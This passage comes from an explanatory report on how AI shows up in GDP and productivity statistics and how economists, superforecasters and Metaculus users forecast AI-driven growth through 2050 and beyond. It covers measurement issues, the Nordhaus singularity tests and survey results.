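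Measuring AI by investment gives it a larger share of output. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. Those sums equal roughly 1.2% and 2.4% of American GDP in 2025. Some of the money goes to warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI, and some goes to data centres in other countries.

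This investment in data centres counts towards GDP as the output of builders, electricians and chip factories, not of AI. Building hotels of equal value instead would have raised GDP this year by just as much. AI produces something only once a data centre is running, and customers may not want enough of its services to repay the cost.

Imports reduce the effect on American GDP further. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported chips from the total after counting them as investment. If spending rose by $380 billion in 2026, all of it in the United States, it would add 1.2% to GDP before imports are subtracted. If 60% of it went on imported equipment, it would add only 0.5%. Part of the increase in spending is also inflation, as Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other things that data centres need.

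Investment also contributes to growth only while it is rising. If the five firms spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their investment would still be the same share of GDP but would add nothing to that year's growth. AI's own output could keep growing, because the data centres built in 2026 would still be in use.

### Adoption and jobs

AI can't raise productivity in firms that don't use it. In October 2024, 23% of American companies in the information sector were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Çakır Melek and Gallin. Surveys of workers usually find more use than surveys of firms, because managers don't know about everything their staff do. A Danish survey from the same year found that 34% of financial advisers and 79% of software developers had used AI. By mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most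 firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

Light use of AI has a small effect on productivity even when the AI works well. Suppose people use AI on tasks that used to take 5% of their working time, and it cuts the time for those tasks by a quarter. Total hours then fall by about 1.25%, less than one year's normal productivity growth.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effects aren't clear in national data. Executives have an incentive to tell investors that their spending on AI is paying off.

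Job growth has been unusually weak for a growing economy. Fortune (2026) reported that American employers added 1.46 million jobs in 2024 but only 181,000 in 2025, a figure revised down from 584,000. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as evidence that AI was starting to raise productivity, which he estimated had grown by 2.7% in 2025.

But slow hiring can have other causes, such as lower immigration, and the jobs data may be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS, but omit them from the unemployment insurance records that BLS later uses to correct its figures. A correction can therefore remove real jobs from the data. This can't explain much of the productivity growth, though. The revision for 2025 removed about 400,000 jobs, or 0.25% of American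 employment, so even if all of them were real, productivity growth that year was overstated by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Researchers can learn more by comparing occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a monthly dashboard, built with the payroll company ADP, that tracks employment in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. If employment falls among programmers but not among plumbers, a general recession is probably not the cause. The comparison can't rule out other causes that affect programmers in particular, such as high interest rates that make it harder for start-ups to raise money. It also misses job gains elsewhere, for example among electricians who wire data centres. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

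### How real GDP counts products that change quickly

The growth of real GDP is an average of the growth in every product, weighted by how much people spend on it:

growth of real GDP = sum of (each product's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

If a product makes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2% to real GDP. American statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once with the old year's prices and once with the new year's, and average the two. They then link these yearly growth rates in a chain. A product that becomes cheap therefore soon loses its weight in measured growth, unless people buy so much more of it that they spend as much on it as before.

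A hypothetical town spends $98 a year on haircuts and $2 on two pictures. AI then starts making the pictures. Every year their price falls by 60% and people buy twice as many, while the price and number of haircuts stay the same. After ten years, the town buys 2,048 pictures a year, about a thousand times as many as at the start, for 21 cents.

| Prices used to add up output | Growth of the town's output over ten years |
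|---|---|
| Those of the first year | 21 times as much output |
| Those of the last year | 0.2% |
| Updated every year, as in official statistics | 6.5% |

Pictures add 1.4% to output in the first year but only 0.2% in the tenth. If this pattern continued forever, output would never rise more than about 7% above its starting level, however many pictures people had. If the price had instead halved each year, so that the town kept spending $2 a year on pictures, output would have grown by 16% in ten years.

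First-year prices give a misleading answer, because nobody would pay $1 each for 2,048 pictures. The official method accounts for the thousandth picture being worth much less than the first. As a result, AI's output can increase enormously while measured growth is slow, even though the method doesn't mistakenly leave AI out of the statistics.

Statisticians also have to adjust for quality, for example by counting a faster chip as more capital. This is fairly easy for chips, whose speed they can test, but harder for legal advice.

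Statistics can miss gains from AI because firms buy much of it as an input. If a tax adviser charges $200 for a return and pays $10 of that for AI, GDP includes the $200 but not a further $10. Statisticians can count the extra returns if AI lets the adviser complete twice as many, but they may record no gain if it only makes the advice better. They also measure many government services by what they cost, so an office that does the same work with fewer staff can seem to produce less.

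*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes several other gaps. When a new product arrives, official figures usually miss the benefit to people who would have paid more than its price, and the omission is largest when the product is free. The GDP-B project tries to measure this benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. GDP also excludes what people make for themselves. Someone who writes a will with a free AI model, instead of paying a lawyer $500, reduces GDP by $500 unless the lawyer finds other work.

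### Full automation with slow measured growth

Trammell argues that even if statisticians fixed all of these gaps, real GDP would still be unreliable over long periods. Real GDP growth tracks how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income. Economists call such tastes homothetic. People's actual tastes are not, since a billionaire spends a much smaller fraction of income on food than someone who is starving.

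In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they gradually shift nearly all their spending to quartets. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would be lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food in both cases.

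This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving work takes up a growing share of the economy. Trammell's slow product differs from Baumol's in being new rather than something people needed all along, and inventors can keep creating such products even after machines do everything.

A second example shows how growth could stay constant while every product's output explodes. Each product gets easier to make until it is free and unlimited, but by then people have moved on to newer ones. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead. The model has no fixed unit of time. If people start buying each product 200 years before it becomes free, the numbers look like this:

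| Time until a product is free | Growth in its quantity, per year | Spending on it, relative to the average product | Growth × relative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.4% | 1.39 | 2% |
| 20 years | 2.2% | 0.92 | 2% |
| 2 years | 11% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 10 weeks | 72% | 0.03 | 2% |

As a product's growth rate rises, its weight in GDP falls by exactly enough to cancel the increase, so real GDP grows by 2% a year forever. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

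Full automation could strengthen the effect in two ways. If machines invent more kinds of product, each may get less research. New products also start in small quantities, so their makers have less practice and may improve them more slowly than established goods.

Trammell thinks explosive growth in real GDP is a natural central expectation if machines automate everything. Machines that can build everything, including more machines, could multiply extremely quickly. Some octopuses can produce 250,000 offspring for each adult in a year, which suggests that any natural limit on the speed of copying is high. But Trammell thinks growth after full automation could also be slower than today's. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently limits growth before the growth rate has risen tenfold. Including the chance that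 growth stays that low after full automation, he puts even odds on it never exceeding ten times the current rate.

The weak point of the argument is that machines would make the new products too. If they can improve computers quickly, it isn't clear why they would be slow to improve whatever people want next. Measured growth would stay low only if people kept wanting things that are hard to make more of, and that is truer of beach houses or performances by a particular person than of most inventions. Still, the argument makes slow GDP growth weaker evidence of slow technological change. Productivity could grow by 3.2% a year until 2122 even if AI made nearly everything sold today almost free.

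### Delayed gains and the 1990s boom

New technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In the second year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. In the third year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce 115 units with the new methods. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the real improvement since the first year is 15%.

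Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the United States was leaving this investment phase, as Fortune reported. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because the J-curve predicts weak productivity early on, and productivity would also be weak if AI were not very useful. To distinguish between these explanations, economists would need to measure the hidden investment directly, such as the hours staff spend reorganising their work.

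Early figures can also hide a boom. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* recounts that in early 1997 BLS reported productivity growth of 0.8% for 1996, then raised the figure to 2.7% over several years of revisions. BLS had obtained better data on hours, and statisticians had begun to count software as investment instead of a running cost. Professional forecasters kept their ten-year forecast at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, which seems low now but was above the growth in official figures at the time. They raised it to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending.

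Today's figures are also provisional. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which BLS raised to 2.4% within weeks. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of the quarterly rate, which was later revised to 4.9%. But statisticians already count software as investment, so that correction can't happen again. Even if the latest annual figure were too low by as much as the first one for 1996, true growth would be about 4.3%, a major boom but far short of explosive growth.

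### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for early signs of explosive growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether computing and AI were about to push growth past a singularity, a point after which it would keep speeding up. He listed changes that should appear in economic data beforehand, and concluded that the singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of his tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of them every month, alongside new ones.

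| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding in 2021 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Still rising |
| Information technology and software dominate capital | Rising, but more than a century away | Still rising |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly falling | Stanford dropped this test |
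| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices fell slowly, except for computers | Not among Stanford's indicators |
| Wages grow faster | Growth was slowing | Real hourly pay rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter |

Pay rose much more slowly than productivity, so labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The wage figure and the labour share both come from BLS. AI GDP is still below 1% of the economy, so AI's owners can't have received most of what workers lost over the decades.

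Stanford dropped the ratio of capital to output as a test because faster growth could come with either a rise or a fall in the ratio. Firms may build up a lot of equipment before it produces much, which would raise the ratio. But if better machines later produced more per dollar of capital, the ratio would fall just as growth took off.

In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The real interest rate, now rated mild, had been neutral in June. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they then have less reason to save, but heavy government borrowing can also raise rates.

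The ratings are less striking given how the lab assigns them. For each indicator, it estimates the range of values that would be normal if the trend had stopped in 2010. A value in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong. Six of the twelve indicators reached the top 20%, compared with the two or three that usually would by chance alone. But an indicator can also score highly because it kept rising after 2010 as it had before. The two rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, have both been rising since long before generative AI.

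Nordhaus's estimates of a century or more have the opposite weakness, because they assume the shares keep rising at a steady pace. If AI GDP kept growing sixfold every two years, as it did between 2023 and 2025, it would go from 0.8% of 2025's GDP to about 5% by 2027 and 29% by 2029. Growth this fast is unlikely to last that long, but a straight-line projection would miss even a much slower acceleration.

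One of Stanford's newer indicators tests more directly whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage from the mine to the finished product. If machines could make more machines without human work, that share would be 100%. So far, it has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

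## What economists and forecasters now expect

Productivity statistics show no clear break so far, so forecasts for the next few decades depend heavily on judgement. Most economists expect AI to speed up American growth a little. AI forecasters tend to expect a larger increase, and some of them think AI that can do all office work may well exist before 2028.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

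Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents earned an hourly or fixed fee, with prizes for the best explanations, so their pay didn't depend on the accuracy of their forecasts.

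Only about 3% of the experts invited to take the survey finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it can't correct for a sample that may be unusually interested in AI.

Respondents judged which of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030:

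- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms have adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

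The next table gives the economists' median forecasts, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true. Growth rates are averages over the five years before 2030 or 2050.

| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if AI is rapid | 2050 if AI is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
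| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10% | 40% | 24% | 62% |

If AI advances rapidly, economists expect output per hour to grow by 3.2% a year in the late 2020s, the same rate that some Metaculus forecasters predicted for the century to 2122. The economists' overall forecast for 2050 is 2.5%, close to the slow path that Jones and Tonetti simulated. Even the 3.2% forecast is far below Jones and Tonetti's fast path.

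The figures for 2050 are also fairly consistent with each other. If participation fell from 62.6% to 55% over 25 years and the number of adults stayed constant, the labour force would shrink by 0.5% a year. This matches the gap between productivity growth of 4.0% and GDP growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to demographic change.

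In these forecasts, AI would outperform people at most tasks, and growth would be fast by recent standards but not explosive. Workers would still receive 45% of income. If AI's owners received everything that workers lost, they would gain only about 10% of GDP. The typical household would gain little. Economists expect median household income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to about $93,000 in 2050, or 0.5% a year after inflation, and to $100,000 if AI progresses rapidly.

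### Differences between the groups

All four groups gave similar forecasts for 2030. They differed more about 2050, especially about what rapid AI would do to growth.

| | Average probability of rapid AI | GDP growth in 2050 | GDP growth in 2050 if AI is rapid | Participation in 2050 if AI is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
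| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

The AI experts' forecasts vary widely around the medians. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of these experts expect GDP to grow by 10% a year or more by 2050, while another quarter expect 3.1% or less. Economists agree more, but each of them is very uncertain. With rapid AI progress, their typical 80% range for 2050 is 1% to 7% for GDP growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation.

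Another panel run by the same institute answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the median in the main survey. They still forecast growth of 2.5% in 2030, and they forecast 3.0% in 2050. The panel's computer scientists expected growth of 5.5% and labor force participation of 50% in 2050 under the rapid scenario. The two samples had different members, so the higher probability doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

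### Why economists expect moderate growth

In their written explanations, economists most often said that firms would take a long time to adopt AI, comparing it to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, which could offset gains from AI. Some argued that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. On TFP, many pointed out that AI requires heavy investment, so much of the gain in output per hour would come from more capital rather than from higher TFP.

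Economists' electricity forecasts show how much they rely on such limits. They expect AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% in 2024 to 8% in 2050, an increase of about 8% a year. If performance per watt also kept improving by 25% a year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, compute would grow by about 35% a year. Output growth could then be as low as 2.5% a year only if extra compute became much less useful or something else held production back.

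According to Karger and colleagues' summary, respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the other obstacles. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble.

Economists disagree more about what AI will do to the economy than about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 to the uncertainty that individual economists expressed. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities for only 0.3%. Cunningham had instead concluded from a review of published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how good AI will become.

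However, the method probably understates disagreement about AI. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may have very different systems in mind, and the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Perhaps few of the economists considered AI that replaces people in every task, since even the rapid scenario describes only "most" tasks. The survey also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them.

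### Metaculus forecasts of productivity and explosive growth

Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US labor productivity be* gives baseline projections of 8% growth in American output per hour between 2025 and 2030, and 17% by 2035, both about 1.6% a year. These projections are starting points, not the crowd's median, and Metaculus lists AI breakthroughs among the factors that could raise the result. At the economists' forecast of 2.0% a year, output per hour would rise about 10% by 2030.

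Metaculus users' forecasts of American productivity differ from one question to another. Those who answered the tournament's own productivity question expected much faster growth. Their medians from around September 2025 implied 3.4% a year between 2025 and 2032, or 18% over five years.

Their expectations for the world after human-level AI are higher still:

| Metaculus question | Median or probability | Middle half of forecasts | Forecasters |
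|---|---|---|---|
| Will world output grow by 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI? | 60% | 36% to 75% | 171 |
| What will average annual world growth be five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI)? | 9.4% | 3.9% to 23.3% | 32 |
| How long after AGI will world output first grow by 25% in a year? | 4.2 years | 1.5 years before to 15 years after | 63 |

The 60% in the first row is the latest available Metaculus figure, from about early 2025, little changed from 59% in late 2024. The other rows come from two Metaculus questions, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) and *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), also as of 2025.

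The medians in the last two rows can both be right if "average annual" growth means the average over all five years after AGI, as it may. If output grew by 3% a year for four years and by 25% in the fifth, the average would be 7%. If the 9.4% median instead refers to the fifth year alone, it looks low beside an even chance that annual growth reaches 25% within about four years of AGI.

Slow productivity growth until 2035 is also compatible with a 60% chance of explosive growth after human-level AI, if that AI arrives late. Even someone who saw a 45% chance of explosive growth before 2035 could give a median forecast of 1.6%, if they put most of the remaining probability on slow growth.

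The economists' and Metaculus users' forecasts are harder to reconcile. If rapid AI arrives by 2030, economists as a group give less than a 10% chance to American growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s. Metaculus users give a 60% chance to at least one year of 30% world growth within fifteen years of human-level AI. Differences between the questions probably don't explain the whole gap, though the very fast growth could be over by the late 2040s or happen mostly outside the United States, and "human-level" may mean better AI than the rapid scenario describes. Metaculus users seem to believe that AI able to do people's work would soon multiply output, while most economists expect slow adoption and bottlenecks to prevent that for at least twenty years.

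Even so, neither group represents everyone with relevant knowledge. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and put its odds at roughly even by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Their estimate is closer to the Metaculus figure but allows much more time.

### What the earliest dates for advanced AI would imply

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects advanced AI far sooner than most economists do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. In an earlier survey of 2,778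 AI researchers, cited by Karger and colleagues, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047.

The main evidence for the new dates is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

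A model that gave such a low probability to what happened needs revision, but one company's estimated pace is weak evidence for new dates. METR's figure is also uncertain, and a speed-up of 1.3 times would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues say their hurried analysis may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

The group's short-range record is mixed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development by its members, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution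 to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind on benchmarks and ahead on this measure, but the results also depend on what the group chooses to grade.

None of these dates is a growth forecast, but the weak-links formula gives a rough idea of what they would imply. Suppose that AI made all cognitive work almost free and that the economy took ten years to absorb the change. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

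| σ | Total gain in output | Added growth per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.1 points |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times as much | 13 points |

If σ is low, even automating all office work by 2028 would produce a boom only a little stronger than that of the late 1990s, followed by slower growth. The gains would be larger if displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs, and smaller if compute stayed expensive.

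Robots would change the result much more. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, so AI would soon do physical work too. If machines could do everything by 2030, the economy of machines described earlier would pass 30% growth in about 2041 or 2063, depending on how fast machines improved. Both dates are more than half a century before 2122. Someone who accepts the early dates for AI but still expects slow growth throughout the century must think that robots will lag far behind, that some human work will remain essential, or that energy, materials or laws will stop the expansion.

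### Projections based on past growth

Most official projections imply slower growth than the economists expect. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine forecasts for 2025–2029 by government agencies, banks and other organisations. Eight put American growth at 1.9–2.1% a year, below the economists' 2.5%, while the White House budget office put it at 2.8%. The two projections that extend to the late 2040s give 1.3% and 1.6%.

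The Congressional Budget Office projects that total factor productivity will grow by 1.1% a year in the late 2040s. If capital receives 40% of income and grows as fast as output, labour productivity grows by 1.1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.8% a year. The office expects lower growth than the economists do, even though it expects 62% of adults to be in the labour force, compared with their 58%. Its projection is a single baseline, so it doesn't give the probability of a very different outcome.

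Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, use data from 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to estimate ranges for income per person over the next hundred years. Their model divides each country's income into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a part specific to the country, then simulates many possible futures in which both parts change slowly, as they have in the past. Evidence from many countries narrows the range for each one, but the ranges after a century are still very wide.

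If American output per hour grew for a century at the rate of its slowest period since 1890, about 1.4% a year, it would rise fourfold. At the rate of its fastest period, 3.2%, it would rise 23-fold. Fast and slow periods would probably offset each other somewhat, so a sensible range is narrower, but nobody knows in advance how long either will last.

This method accounts for the effects of wars, depressions and inventions on growth without anyone having to predict each event. But no country in the data had machines that could replace people in every kind of work, so the data can't show how such an economy would grow. Someone using this method in 1750 would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

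### The accuracy of earlier forecasts

The 2022 tournament forecast that productivity would grow about 2.5% a year, which matches the growth of output per hour in American business between 2023 and mid-2026. This is the tournament's only productivity forecast that can be checked against published statistics so far, and the comparison is rough because the forecast covered the whole economy. The later median of $78.50 for 2025 is a weaker test because forecasters entered it when most of the year was over.

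Good forecasting results over three and a half years are weak evidence of accuracy over the next hundred. The superforecasters in Karger's survey earned that title mainly in contests about world politics. Their skill persisted over several years of these contests, but it has not been shown to last for decades. The survey's forecasts for 2030 will provide a useful check, but they won't offer a quick test of its forecasts for 2050.

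Past projections of productivity have been both too high and too low. Between 1948 and 1973, American output per hour grew by about 3.2% a year. At that rate, it would have quadrupled between 1973 and 2018, but it only about doubled. Before the internet boom, professional forecasters underestimated growth. In both cases, recent growth was a poor guide to what followed. Economists who now expect 2.5% growth in output per hour in 2050 could be wrong by a percentage point in either direction, even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

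### How a median can hide two different futures

Karger and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecaster who gives a 60% chance to growth of about 2% and a 40% chance to growth of about 8%. With the spread they assume around each figure, the forecaster's median is 2.6% and the average is 4.4%. The average falls between 4% and 5.5%, a range to which the forecaster gives only about a 0.1% chance, and the median reflects only the slower-growth scenario.

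The same can happen over a century. Suppose that without an explosion growth averages about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With one, it averages about 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. (An average of 12% could come from forty years at 30% and sixty years at 1.4%.)

| Chance of an explosion | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
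| 20% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| 51% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 9.1% | 12.6% | 8.0% |

Raising the chance of an explosion from zero to 40% adds only 0.7 points to the median. Raising it from 40% to 51%, a much smaller change in the forecaster's beliefs, more than doubles the median.

The row for 51% closely resembles the Metaculus community's early 2023 forecast of world growth in 2122, which had a median of 5.6% and quartiles of 1.9% and 11.5%. The forecasters may therefore have been almost evenly split between those who expected slow growth and those who expected explosive growth, which would help explain why one new answer could move the median so far. But a single broad distribution could produce the same three numbers, and the March 2025 forecast, with an upper quartile of 7.2%, fits that row less well.

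There doesn't seem to be a split of this kind behind the economists' median for 2050. They forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the three scenarios. Weighted by the probabilities they assigned, these average 2.6%, almost the same as their overall forecast of 2.5%. Because they expect moderate growth in every scenario, their median would hardly change if they thought rapid AI progress much more likely.

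Averages have the opposite problem, because a few extreme outcomes can dominate them. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* simulates two economies many times, one with autonomous AI agents and one where AI remains a tool. Agents raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average, but the median gain is 2.6 points. RAND reports that the economy with agents is nearly four times as large as the other by 2045. A constant gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after twenty years, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth probably accounts for much of the rest.

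Under the assumptions in the mixture table, a forecaster who gave a median of 3.2% for 2122 could put the chance of explosive growth at 48%.
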